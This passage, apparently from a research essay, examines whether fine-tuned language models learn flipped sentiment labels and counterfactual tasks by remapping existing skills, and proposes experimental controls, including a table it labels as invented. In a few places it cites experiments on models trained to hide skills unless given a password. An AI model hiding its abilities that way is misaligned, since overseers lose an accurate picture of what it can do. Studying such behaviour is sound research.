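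There is another reason this finding may not apply to reversed reviews. Mallen and colleagues' models had to keep the correct answers available because the same fine-tuning rewarded them in Alice's prompts. A model trained only on flipped labels gets no such reward. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) partly addresses this concern. Its probes recovered both a model's own answer and the correct one in addition problems, including ones the model got wrong without any training to err. This confirms that a correct answer can be readable inside a model that outputs something else. However, the experiments mainly used one small model, Gemma 2B IT, and an ordinary mistake may have little in common with a trained reversal.

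### From survival to use

Label flips make probing even less informative. If a model reliably reverses its ratings, a probe on the last layer can recover the ordinary ratings by flipping its sign. The probe will therefore find ordinary sentiment whether the model kept f or replaced it. Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing errors that were not negations.

Removal is a better test, but it has a similar difficulty. We would have to find the parts of the network that produced ordinary ratings before the flipped training and disable those same parts afterwards, because erasing everything that correlates with sentiment would break the reversed answers however the model had been producing them. The table gives the expected results for a model that scores 95% on reversed reviews.

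| How the model produces reversed ratings | Probe for ordinary sentiment | Disable what fine-tuning added | Disable the original rating parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the review as before, then swaps | Succeeds | Ordinary ratings return | Reversed score falls toward 50% |
| Uses a separate route and leaves the old one idle | Succeeds | Ordinary ratings may return | Reversed score stays near 95% |
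| Has rebuilt the original rating parts to give reversed ratings | Succeeds, at least near the output | Ordinary ratings don't simply return | Reversed score falls toward 50% |

To identify the first row, we would need to run two tests on the same model, one disabling the added part and the other disabling the original parts. The first test alone isn't enough because it could also restore ordinary ratings in a model with two separate routes. The second would also ruin a model that had rebuilt the original parts.

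Jain and colleagues carried out the first kind of removal on a fine-tuned counting task, and Halawi and colleagues did something similar with flipped prompts. Raghu and colleagues froze the features, which guaranteed their use. None of them, nor Mallen and colleagues, disabled f in a language model fine-tuned on flipped labels to see whether the flipped answers failed. For reversed film reviews, it is reasonable to expect from related experiments that f survives, but it is still a prediction that the new answers depend on it.

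The result might well be mixed. Removing Halawi and colleagues' five heads closed well under half of the gap, perhaps because other parts of the network had the same effect. If disabling the original rating parts took a flipped model from, say, 95% to 70%, the reversed answers would depend partly on the old knowledge.

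## Which counterfactual tasks need more than a remapping

Reversed film reviews are an unusually simple counterfactual task because the change affects only the final answer. Other tasks change something used earlier in working out the answer, such as the order of the alphabet or the number at which a column of digits carries. Experimenters use these tasks to test whether a model has a general skill or only a habit that works under the usual conditions. But a low score is hard to interpret unless we know what the changed task requires beyond f.

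The table lists six designs, roughly in order of what they add to f.

| Design | Example | Ordinary answer | New answer | What the model must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output relabelling | Give the coordinates of "east" on a map turned by 180 degrees | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | A swap of finished answers |
| Input re-encoding | Replace the last letter of "q r s t" with the next letter, in an alphabet where b and u have changed places | q r s u | q r s b | A swap of b and u before and after |
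| Changed step | Add 47 and 28 in base 9 | 75 | 76 | A carry at nine instead of ten |
| Composition | Double the last letter of "cat", then reverse the result | "catt" or "tac", one skill at a time | "ttac" | Passing one result on to the next skill |
| Missing facts | Translate a sentence into a language the model has never seen | None | The translation | Vocabulary and grammar |
| Unsystematic reassignment | Give each review the label that a coin toss picks | "Positive" | Whatever the coin decides | One remembered bit per review |

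Coin-toss labels, as before, test only memory.

### Two sums with the same answer

A counterfactual task can be solved by relabelling outputs exactly when inputs with the same ordinary answer always have the same counterfactual answer. T is then a table that lists the new answer for each old one. If two inputs share an old answer but need different new ones, no such T exists, because it would have to map one answer to two.

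Reversed reviews pass this test, but base-9 addition doesn't. In base 10, 47 + 28 and 71 + 4 both equal 75. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine. The 7 and 8 in the first sum make fifteen, which is one nine with six left over, so the answer is 76. The second sum has no carry, so its answer is still 75. A rule that uses only the base-10 answer therefore can't give the correct base-9 answer for both sums.

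But someone who has only ever added in base 10 can still do both sums. In base 9, 47 means 4 × 9 + 7, or 43, and 28 means 2 × 9 + 8, or 26. These add up to 69, which is 7 × 9 + 6, so the base-9 answer is 76. The second sum becomes 64 + 4 = 68, or 7 × 9 + 5, which gives 75. If E converts the numbers into base 10 and D converts the result back, then

target(x) = D(f(E(x)))

and every step uses ordinary school arithmetic.

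We can also get the base-9 answer by correcting the base-10 one. We add the numbers as usual, then add 1 if the units column reached nine and 10 if the tens column did, counting anything carried into it. This works because a carry in base 9 removes nine from a column instead of ten, so it leaves one more behind. For 47 + 28 this gives 75 + 1, and for 71 + 4 it gives 75 + 0. Two-digit sums have only four possible corrections (0, 1, 10 and 11), so once we have the ordinary answer we need at most 2 more bits, which we can get from the columns.

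Failing the test therefore rules out only a T that has no access to the question. Passing is good evidence of a simple remapping when a few answers cover many inputs, as in film ratings. If every question had its own ordinary answer, any target would pass, but T might have to list a replacement for each answer.

### What GPT-4 did in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time on 11 counterfactual tasks, including base-9 addition. It also included comprehension checks, simpler questions that a model can answer only if it has understood the changed condition. In the arithmetic check, the model had to give the next whole number in the new base. These are GPT-4's results on two-digit addition.

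| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a request to think step by step | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| With that request | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| With that request and 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Comprehension check | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

GPT-4 usually understood what base 9 was but got most of the sums wrong. Wu and colleagues found similar drops in performance across their tasks. They concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on narrow procedures that don't transfer to new conditions.

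Carrying at eight is no harder to describe than carrying at nine, yet without step-by-step reasoning GPT-4 did far better in base 8 than in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute this to base 8 being more common in text. A transformation T that is short to describe is therefore not always available to the model.

The low score in base 9 is weaker evidence that GPT-4 lacked a necessary skill, because errors in familiar steps could explain the whole drop. Suppose GPT-4 converted both numbers to base 10, added them and converted the result back. It got base-10 addition right 98.2% of the time. If it got each of the three conversions right 73% of the time, it would score about 38%, close to the actual 38.6%.

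Compounding errors could also explain why GPT-4's accuracy falls more slowly in base 10 than in base 9 as numbers get longer, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. From two digits to four, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. If each column has the same chance of being right, the four-digit score should be the square of the two-digit score. That predicts 15% for base 9, almost exactly what they measured, and 96% for base 10. The calculation doesn't fit bases 11 and 16, where accuracy fell to about 9% instead of the predicted 32% and 55%, perhaps partly because those bases need letters as extra digits.

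The worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. Sixteen sums are too few to have taught it arithmetic, but they spelled out the reasoning, so they may have shown it the procedure as well as the goal. Wu and colleagues note that the gains were levelling off by the sixteenth example and doubt that more examples would close the gap.

### Simple changes with large drops

One of the largest drops in accuracy came from an output relabelling. The models had to give coordinates for three objects from their compass directions, sometimes on a map whose axes had changed. When the map is turned by 180 degrees, the new answer is just the old one with both signs reversed. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 9% on this version, although it passed every comprehension check. The accuracy of Google's PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 91%. So at least some language models can do the reversal,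 and a task's place in the list of designs doesn't predict how well a given model will do on it.

A change that looks like a re-encoding can affect more of a task, as an example from programming shows. Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers positions in lists and strings from 1 instead of 0. In Python, "qrstu"[4] is "u", and in ThonPy it is "t". Converting ThonPy to Python requires subtracting one from these positions but leaving dictionary keys unchanged. Both appear in square brackets, so the conversion requires knowing what kind of object each pair of brackets belongs to. When GPT-4 had to predict what programs would output, its accuracy fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in ThonPy.

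In the chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%, even though it always identified the starting squares correctly. Someone who can follow a game from any position needs only the new starting position. If a model has mostly learned which moves are legal in standard openings, a remapping can reuse much less of what it learned. The result suggests that GPT-4's chess competence was closer to the second kind. The most useful thing a counterfactual task can reveal may be how general the existing competence was.

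Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are "more superficial" and may let a model convert the task back to the ordinary one. In their logic problems, for example, a model could replace "headphones" with "dogs", solve the familiar version and change the word back. Similarly, a musician asked for a note in a transposed melody might recall it in the usual key and then move it to the requested one. A model that did the same could score lower just because of the extra step, though they add that relying on this method may itself show overfitting to the usual key.

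Wu and colleagues disagree with the remapping view on this last point. They count the detour against the model because a general grasp of a melody shouldn't depend on any particular key, while the remapping view treats the detour as the way the model reuses existing knowledge. Both views can be right about the same model, which may lack an abstract representation of the melody and still need no new competence to transpose it.

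### Reasoning models in unfamiliar bases

Those results are for models from 2023. Later reasoning models, which write out long calculations before answering, should be better at chaining familiar steps. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on the changed-base problems from *Reasoning or Reciting?*. GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100 on the final outcome, o4-mini-high 80.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4.

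These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 23.4% or 38.6%, because Yang and colleagues used F1, which combines precision and recall, and gave the models a correct diagram of how the parts of each problem depended on one another. They also tested separately whether models could identify the changed condition. On most of their 11 datasets, models were good at this but weaker at working out the consequences. This resembles the difference between noticing a label flip and applying it reliably.

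*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight reasoning models on arithmetic in bases 7 and 10, using numbers of one to ten digits. With 32 attempts at each problem, the models solved all the base-10 additions but on average failed to solve 40% of the base-7 multiplications.

Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Repeated attempts are more informative here than on a yes/no task, because a sum can have several hundred possible values and 32 random guesses would rarely include the right one. If every problem had the same 8% chance of being solved on each attempt, 32 attempts would solve about 93% of them. The model seems to have had a workable method for nearly all the problems but carried it out correctly only occasionally.

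On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, the same model solved nothing in 32 attempts. Multiplication takes far more work than addition, although the method for changing bases is the same: convert the numbers, do the ordinary operation and convert back. Liu and colleagues limited each attempt to 10,240 tokens (pieces of text), which could hurt a model that takes many steps. They caution that failure in a limited number of attempts doesn't prove a permanent limit on what a model can do.

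### Shuffled alphabets

The longest argument about input re-encoding concerns puzzles in which "a b c d" changes to "a b c e" and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on these puzzles, and concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested that conclusion with invented alphabets. Some had 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others used symbols instead of letters. The solver always saw the new alphabet. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed about the same whatever the alphabet, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%.

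Misunderstanding the alphabets can't explain GPT-4's drop. When Lewis and Mitchell asked it for the next letter in an invented alphabet, it was always right, and it was nearly always right about the previous letter. People also did worse on some puzzles. When a puzzle had one added complication, such as a longer string to change, their average score fell to 35.8%, only slightly above GPT-3's 33.3%.

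Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave a different explanation. They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires converting each letter into its position in the list, and language models are known to be bad at counting. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It performed about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

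One of their puzzles used an alphabet beginning x y l k w b f z t n and ending p d i c s e. If "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", what does "p d i c" become? Counting from 1, the first string changes from 6 7 8 9 to 6 7 8 10. The second string is 21 22 23 24, so it should become 21 22 23 25, or "p d i s". The code converts letters to numbers and back, and the step in between is a familiar puzzle. The same D(f(E(x))) works for base 9.

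Some of the improvement, however, may have come from extra reasoning rather than from counting. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. They also tested the version with code on only 120 problems because they had to mark its answers by hand.

Lewis and Mitchell reply that these puzzles don't require counting. A solver needs to know only what comes after "c" in this alphabet, and GPT-4 could answer questions like that. They note that code helped less on puzzles that involved sorting a string or repairing a letter out of sequence. They also object that counting positions defeats the puzzles' purpose of testing abstract ideas such as "the next one".

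GPT-4 could find the next letter in a new alphabet and solve the puzzle in the ordinary one, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. This failure doesn't show that the task required a new competence. GPT-4 succeeded with code, but the code turned each puzzle into a familiar kind, so that success isn't evidence that it had a new competence.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments, in which the solver fills in a missing entry in a grid of digits, suggests that re-encoding isn't always the difficult part. Replacing all the digits with symbols barely lowered GPT-4's accuracy, from 81.0% to 79.2%. Moving the blank away from the bottom right corner cut its accuracy to 47.7%, although it could say where the blank was. The symbol version left out puzzles that depend on numerical order, so the models never had to look up a new sequence. This fits the idea that looking up an unfamiliar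 order causes much of the trouble with shuffled alphabets. Moving the blank may make the puzzles harder because the model can no longer fill it just by continuing the pattern to the end.

Re-encoding can also hide the old knowledge instead of requiring the model to transform it. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Korgul and colleagues, 2025) respells the words in Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, in which people work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The respelling preserves the steps of the solution but makes the language hard to recognise. On average, models did worse with the new spelling. Unlike the solver of a shuffled-alphabet puzzle, the model doesn't get the key, so it can't just convert the words back and use what it remembers. The drop is therefore better evidence that models had been relying on knowledge of the language than that they can't apply a remapping.

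### When combining skills is the new skill

Base 9 and the shuffled alphabets both reduce to a chain of old skills, but a model that can do each step can still fail at the chain. Some of this loss occurs even when no skill is missing, because every step has to succeed in the same attempt. Suppose a model solves each of two independent problems 30% of the time. It will solve both in the same attempt only 9% of the time. With eight attempts at each problem separately, it has an 89% chance of solving each at least once, but with eight attempts at the pair, it has only a 53% chance of solving both in the same attempt. Liu and colleagues prove this inequality in general.

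Training can still improve a model's ability to chain steps. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual operations on strings of letters, using meaningless names so that it couldn't guess what they did. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on problems that combined two operations. The model got better at longer combinations it hadn't practised. The improvement also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual steps. Fine-tuning on example solutions to the same combined problems didn't have these effects.

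This is good evidence that a model can learn to combine skills. Each combination can still be described briefly, by naming the operations and their order. But if training on some combinations improves performance on many others, the model has learned more than the combinations it was trained on. A counterfactual task can therefore be a short remapping of old skills and still give a model practice in a general ability that it had only weakly.

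### Facts that no rearrangement supplies

A model can't produce a word it has never seen by combining what it already knows. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested models on translating Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models had a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang on a 0-to-100 measure of overlap in short runs of characters. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

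When a model translates a low-resource language using a grammar book, it gets facts about the language from the materials provided, but it still relies on its existing knowledge of English and ability to use a reference book. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated examples and very little from its explanations of grammar. The models evidently picked up useful pairings of words and phrases, but their scores are weak evidence that they learned the grammar from the explanations.

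There is no sharp line between re-encoding and missing knowledge. The same calculation that gave 21.8 bits for ten labels gives about 88 bits for a complete shuffle of the 26 letters and about 8,500 bits for a shuffle of the meanings of 1,000 English words. Both shuffles are permutations, but learning the second is much like learning a new vocabulary. A real language also has its own grammar and words that don't match English ones, which makes the remapping even longer.

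### If every skill is a transformation of old ones

One objection to this gradual slope is that if base-9 addition counts as old knowledge because old skills can produce it, then so does almost everything else. Multiplication, for example, is repeated addition. A neural network mostly multiplies, adds and applies a few simple functions, so every skill it acquires is a transformation of those operations. By that reasoning, pretraining teaches a model nothing, which is absurd.

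Transformations differ in how much information it takes to specify them. Reversing film ratings takes a short instruction, but producing film ratings from multiplication and addition requires specifying the network's weights, which may be billions of numbers. We can therefore measure how much f helps by comparing the length of the target's description with f and without it. f shortens the description much less for a vocabulary the model has never seen than for a label flip.

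A long description is a sign of new competence only if what the model learns from it also works beyond the training examples. This excludes labels assigned by coin toss, because memorizing them doesn't help predict new ones.

This reply concedes that novelty is a matter of degree. Nobody can say at how many bits a remapping becomes a new skill, and the number of bits a task needs depends on what the model already knows. A shuffled alphabet may need a long explanation for one model and a few words for another, and each skill a model gains can shorten the explanation it needs for other tasks. So an experimenter can't certify that a counterfactual task requires a new skill for every model, or even for the next version of the same model.

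A task with a short description can still take an enormous amount of work. Anyone who can divide can, in principle, factor a 40-digit number by trying one divisor after another, but this could take around 10²⁰ divisions. We wouldn't say that a model that can divide already knows how to factor such numbers. A measure of a remapping's difficulty therefore has to include the steps needed to carry it out as well as the length of its description, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. The number of steps hardly matters for reversed reviews, where the swap is a single step, but it may account for most of the difficulty of long multiplication in base 7.

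## Controls that separate a remapping from a new competence

An experimenter could test the rival explanations by fine-tuning copies of one model on the same reviews and varying the labels, what the model knew beforehand, or which of its parts can change. Donoway and colleagues advise using the same order of examples in every comparison, or averaging over several orders, because the total loss from predicting labels one at a time depends on their order.

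### Ordinary, flipped and shuffled labels

A model that already rates 95% of reviews correctly should still score about 95% after training on the ordinary labels. If its score falls, the training procedure is damaging f, and a poor result on flipped labels would be weak evidence that the flip itself is hard to learn.

The model starts at 5% accuracy on the flipped labels. If it already has a reversed skill, or needs only a little extra computation, it should catch up within a few dozen examples. If overriding a prior is hard, the model should learn slowly or level off at a lower accuracy. If the reversed task requires a new competence, the model should need about as many examples as one that has never learned to rate reviews.

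*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) ran both versions on SST-2 while studying how to choose answer words. It fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words, to complete "It was ..." after each sentence from a film review, using 16 training examples per class.

| Word for good / word for bad | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7% |
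| cat / dog | 91.5% |
| dog / cat | 86.2% |
| terrible / great | 83.2% |
| New, untrained output layer instead of words | 81.4% |

Before training, RoBERTa scored 83.6% with the ordinary words, so it would have scored about 16% with the swapped ones. After fine-tuning on 32 examples, it scored 83.2% with the swapped words, which is direct evidence that fine-tuning can teach a flip quickly.

The score with flipped labels still ended 9.5 points below the score with ordinary labels, but some of that gap comes from losing a helpful prior, which the labels "cat" and "dog" also lack. The two cat/dog assignments average 88.9%, so contradicting the prior lowered the score by at most about 6 points compared with having no prior. That difference could be chance, because the flipped score had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across five training sets.

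Reassigning the answer words lowered accuracy more on SNLI, where the model has to judge how two sentences are logically related. Moving "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" to the wrong relations reduced accuracy from 77.2% to 60.6%. RoBERTa had scored only 49.5% on this task before training. When f is weak, each label gives less evidence about the remapping, so the remapping view predicts a larger drop here, though three labels are also harder to reassign than two.

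The unsystematic control shuffles the labels among the reviews, which keeps the number of each label the same but removes the rule. Wang and colleagues grade models against the ordinary labels when the examples are randomised and against the new labels when the labels are flipped. In a fine-tuning experiment, it's worth grading the shuffled run against the flipped labels too, because shuffled training could break the model's old habit without teaching it the new rule. If the shuffled run's accuracy on the flipped labels rises from 5% to 50%, losing the old habit could account for half of a 90-point gain in the flipped run.

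The experimenter should repeat the shuffled run several times and record the loss as well as the accuracy. In the classifier with a single adjustable number s, shuffled labels leave s near zero. If s happens to stop just below zero, the classifier scores 95% on the flip even though it gives both labels nearly equal probability every time. The loss would show this because it would still be close to 1 bit per label.

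Neutral labels are a useful additional control. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used them in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* to test whether models already had a concept. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activations by either zeroing random entries (dropout) or adding random numbers (noise), and gave it examples that named the disturbance, correctly in some prompts and with the names swapped in others. They then repeated this with arbitrary names such as X and Y.

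Qwen3-32B learned less well from the swapped names than from the real ones. Exchanging X and Y made a much smaller difference, and the direction of that difference depended on which disturbance was stronger. This is good evidence that the real names carried a prior. But Fornasiere and colleagues also propose that if a model can learn the swapped names, it is learning a new signal unrelated to what it knew. That doesn't follow, because a model that already knew which disturbance was which could learn to exchange the names.

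### The flip before and after teaching f

The most informative comparison would start with a model that can read reviews but can't rate them, perhaps an early pretraining checkpoint. The experimenter fine-tunes one copy directly on flipped labels, and teaches another copy ordinary ratings before fine-tuning it on the same flipped labels.

If the flip needs only f and an easy step, the first copy should learn it slowly and the second quickly. If quick learning requires a stored skill for reversed ratings, the second copy should also be slow, because it was never taught that skill. If the main difficulty is contradicting a confident answer, training on ordinary ratings could even make the flip harder to learn.

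No study here compares a flip before and after teaching f. Donoway and colleagues' pre-teaching experiment has the right structure, but its targets used the taught skill without reversing it.

A chance score isn't enough to show that a model lacks f. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models of this kind scored barely above chance before training, but after 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant yes than when "yes" and "no" were swapped. Pretraining must have left it with some leaning that helped it learn the ordinary labels. A model that really lacks f should learn the ordinary and flipped labels equally slowly.

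How recently the model learned f may also matter. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, small models trained from the start to hide a skill needed 2 to 4 times as much data to recover it as models that learned to hide it later. A newly taught rating habit may similarly be easier to overturn than one learned in pretraining.

### Partial flips, small changes and instructions

An experimenter can also flip the ratings of only the horror reviews and test the model on documentaries. The flip should carry over if training adds one general swap, but not if the model learns separate new associations for horror. A failure to carry over is ambiguous, though, because a swap that applies only to horror films also fits the training data.

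With star ratings, the experimenter can hold back a class instead of a topic. They might reverse the scale, so that one star becomes five, and leave out all the five-star reviews. A model that gives those reviews one star has learned the reversal as a rule. With an arbitrary reassignment of stars, the model could label the missing class correctly only by elimination.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide skills unless given a password, then fine-tuned them on 512 good answers from a single domain. In mathematics, this recovered the hidden ability in the other domains too. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the recovery usually carried over well, though the extent varied. These results show that training on one domain can change behaviour in others, but they are only a partial precedent because the models were recovering correct answers, not learning reversed ones.

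Training only a few parameters tests how small the added step is. If the model learns the flip with a few hundred trainable parameters, those parameters can't be storing a new ability to read reviews. Failure is weaker evidence, since the chosen parameters may be in the wrong place. Bornschein and colleagues found that, on 23 ordinary reasoning tasks, training small adapters worked about as well as training all of Gemma-2-9B (70.2% against 69.7% after up to 150 examples). Their adapter results don't cover the flipped task.

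*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* makes an even smaller change, pushing a model's activations along a direction between ordinary and flipped financial labels. Its formula predicts how the flipped label's probability changes with the strength of the push. This makes it plausible that a simple internal change can produce part of the flip, but the experiment involved no fine-tuning.

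Two further tests check whether the model could already reverse its ratings and whether it uses its original rating mechanism after training. Before any training, the experimenter can instruct the model to rate each review and give the opposite answer. If it succeeds, it could already make the swap, though training might still teach it to produce the reversed answers another way. After training on the flip, the experimenter can disable the components that produced the original ratings in one copy of the model and an equal number of unrelated components in another. If the reversed answers depend on the original rating mechanism, only the first copy should become much less accurate on the flipped task.

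### Networks whose labels keep changing

Research on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, includes a much longer test of relabelling. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained networks on a million images, one at a time, and permuted the labels every 2,500 images. They point out that a network can adapt to each new labelling by changing only its last layer.

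After each permutation of the labels, a learner with perfect features could pick up each class's new label from a single mistake. With ten classes, it would get at most 10 images in 2,500 wrong, or 0.4%.

The real networks were far from this. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, networks trained with the standard optimiser AdamW peaked at slightly above 40% accuracy. Networks trained with methods that protected important weights from change kept improving.

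Elsayed and Mahmood also measured plasticity, the fraction of the loss on an example that one training step removes. Most methods kept their plasticity on CIFAR-10, so the networks could still adjust. Elsayed and Mahmood blame forgetting, in which training overwrites features that would have remained useful. A simple remapping was available, but ordinary training didn't reliably find it.

However, these networks started untrained and had to learn to recognise the images while the labels kept changing, so many may never have learned a good f. A version with 100 classes is closer to fine-tuning, because it trained two layers on top of frozen features from a pretrained network. Methods that protected old weights again did best, so forgetting can matter even when the features are frozen.

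The difficulty also depends on the data. *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent* (2023), an earlier version of the work, found permuted labels on handwritten digits so easy that every method did very well. In the 2024 experiments, which used 47 classes of letters and digits, most methods lost plasticity, and several became less accurate over time. Flipping two film labels once is probably closer to the easy digits task, but training the whole network too aggressively could still degrade f.

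Elsayed and Mahmood permuted the pixels of the digit images instead of the labels. This makes the old features useless, so the network has to learn new ones. A pixel permutation is also a fixed rule, but specifying one for 784 pixels takes about 6,400 bits, compared with 21.8 bits for a permutation of ten labels.

### What else could make the flip fast or slow

A confident prior delays the flip even if the extra step is simple. An experimenter can isolate this effect by dividing the model's output scores by a constant before training, which lowers its confidence without changing its answers. If the flip then goes much faster, confidence caused at least part of the delay. If the model still levels off below its score on neutral labels, something besides the delay is also limiting it.

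Changing the answer format can affect learning as much as the flip does. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, models learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", although both pairs fit the task equally well, and the gap closed only at 256 examples. Slow learning with unusual answer words may therefore have nothing to do with contradiction.

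*Pre-trained Token-replaced Detection Model as Few-shot Learner* (2022) retested the fill-in-the-word method on sentences from film reviews, placing the answer either after the review or before it. Swapping "great" and "terrible" lowered accuracy by 6.2 points when the answer came after the review (from 88.6% to 82.4%) and by 18.2 points when it came before (from 85.6% to 67.4%). Testing only one layout could therefore have made the flip seem fairly easy or quite hard, depending on the layout chosen.

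The paper's own method, built on a model pretrained to spot replaced words, learned the swapped words better than "dog" and "cat", scoring 89.2% and 79.6% respectively when the answer came after the review. We might expect this if reversing an existing distinction is easier than attaching it to new words. But the fill-in-the-word method did better with "dog" and "cat" in both layouts, so the result also depends on the model.

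Short answers may also slow learning because they carry little information. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered hidden skills that models already had, and often needed only one worked solution when the skill involved writing a long answer, but a few hundred examples when it involved answering multiple-choice questions.

Learning rate is another possible cause of an accuracy gap between ordinary and flipped labels. Bornschein and colleagues found that choosing the learning rate and number of passes separately for each task, rather than using one setting for all tasks, raised the average accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma from 60.2% to 69.7% with up to 150 examples. If an experimenter tunes these settings on ordinary labels and reuses them for the flipped ones, that choice alone could produce a gap of that size. Experimenters should run the same search over settings for both versions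 and also report results at a shared setting.

Finally, the pretraining text may already contain the reversed task. Some ordinary rating scales are reversed, such as German school grades, where 1 is the best. Drawing a rule at random after pretraining makes it much less likely that the model has already learned that rule. There are 44 ways to reassign the five star ratings so that every rating changes, and specifying one takes about 5.5 bits. If a model learns most of them about as fast as a plain reversal, it probably didn't have a stored skill for each.

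### One complete run with invented results

This table shows invented results for an experiment that runs all the controls on sentiment. The scores are percentages on new reviews, averaged over repeated runs. Each row is scored against the labels used in its training unless otherwise noted.

| Training examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 96 |
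| Flipped labels | 5 | 12 | 71 | 92 | 94 |
| Neutral labels, both assignments averaged | 50 | 66 | 88 | 94 | 95 |
| Shuffled labels, graded against the flip | 5 | 9 | 31 | 49 | 50 |
| Ordinary labels, model without f | 50 | 50 | 52 | 59 | 72 |
| Flipped labels, model without f | 50 | 50 | 52 | 58 | 71 |
| Flipped labels, same model after learning f | 6 | 14 | 69 | 91 | 93 |
| Flip on horror only, tested on documentaries | 5 | 10 | 64 | 88 | 91 |
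| Flipped labels, training a few hundred parameters | 5 | 10 | 66 | 90 | 92 |

Without training on the flip, a model told to give the opposite rating scores 91%. After full training on the flip, disabling the parts it originally used for rating lowers its reversed score from 94% to 57%, while disabling the same number of unrelated parts lowers it only to 92%.

With 16 examples, accuracy with flipped labels reaches 71%, well above the 50% that a model could get by losing its prior, but still 17 points below accuracy with neutral labels. With 256 examples the gap is only one point, so contradicting the prior delayed learning but caused no lasting loss of accuracy.

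The model without f learns ordinary and flipped labels equally slowly, which confirms that it had no useful prior. Once it has learned ordinary ratings, it learns flipped ones almost as fast as the original model does. Nobody had taught it a reversed skill, so fast learning doesn't require a stored one. The removal test shows that the original model's reversed answers depend on its old ratings. Together, these results support the view that the original model learns the flip by adding an easily learned step to f.

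Other results would change this conclusion. If the flip levelled off at 80% while neutral labels reached 95%, and no learning rate or layout closed the gap, overriding the prior would be a lasting difficulty. If the newly taught model learned the flip slowly while the original learned it quickly, the original might well have already had a reversed skill.

| Pattern of results | Most reasonable verdict |
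|---|---|
| Flip catches up with neutral labels, is slow without f and fast after teaching f, and fails when the original rating parts are disabled | Old competence plus a cheap step |
| Flip is fast in the original model but slow after teaching only f, and survives disabling the original rating parts | A separate reversed skill that was already there |
| Flip rises above 50% but stays below neutral labels at every learning rate and layout | f is present, but overriding the prior remains difficult |
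| Flip starts slowly, catches up, and makes later flips on unrelated tasks faster | The model has also learned a general skill of overriding |
| Flip and shuffled labels both end near 50%, with a loss near 1 bit | The prior has weakened, with no sign of the new rule |
| Flip is good on training reviews and near 50% on new ones | Memorised labels |
| Flip is as slow as for a model without f, and training only a few parameters fails | A new competence, or f rebuilt from scratch; the removal test and a lower learning rate may help separate these |

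The published results cover only some of this. The film-sentence experiments compare ordinary, flipped and arbitrary answer words after fine-tuning, and Donoway and colleagues measured shuffled labels. None of these studies runs all three tests of the flip (teaching f, transfer between topics and removal of f) in the same model. The studies also use different models and formats, so their results can't be reliably combined into one pattern.

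### The flip in a weak-to-strong experiment

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the experimenter can flip every label from the weak supervisor. The supervisor then makes exactly the same errors in the ordinary and flipped versions, so any difference in the student's result comes from the student or its training.

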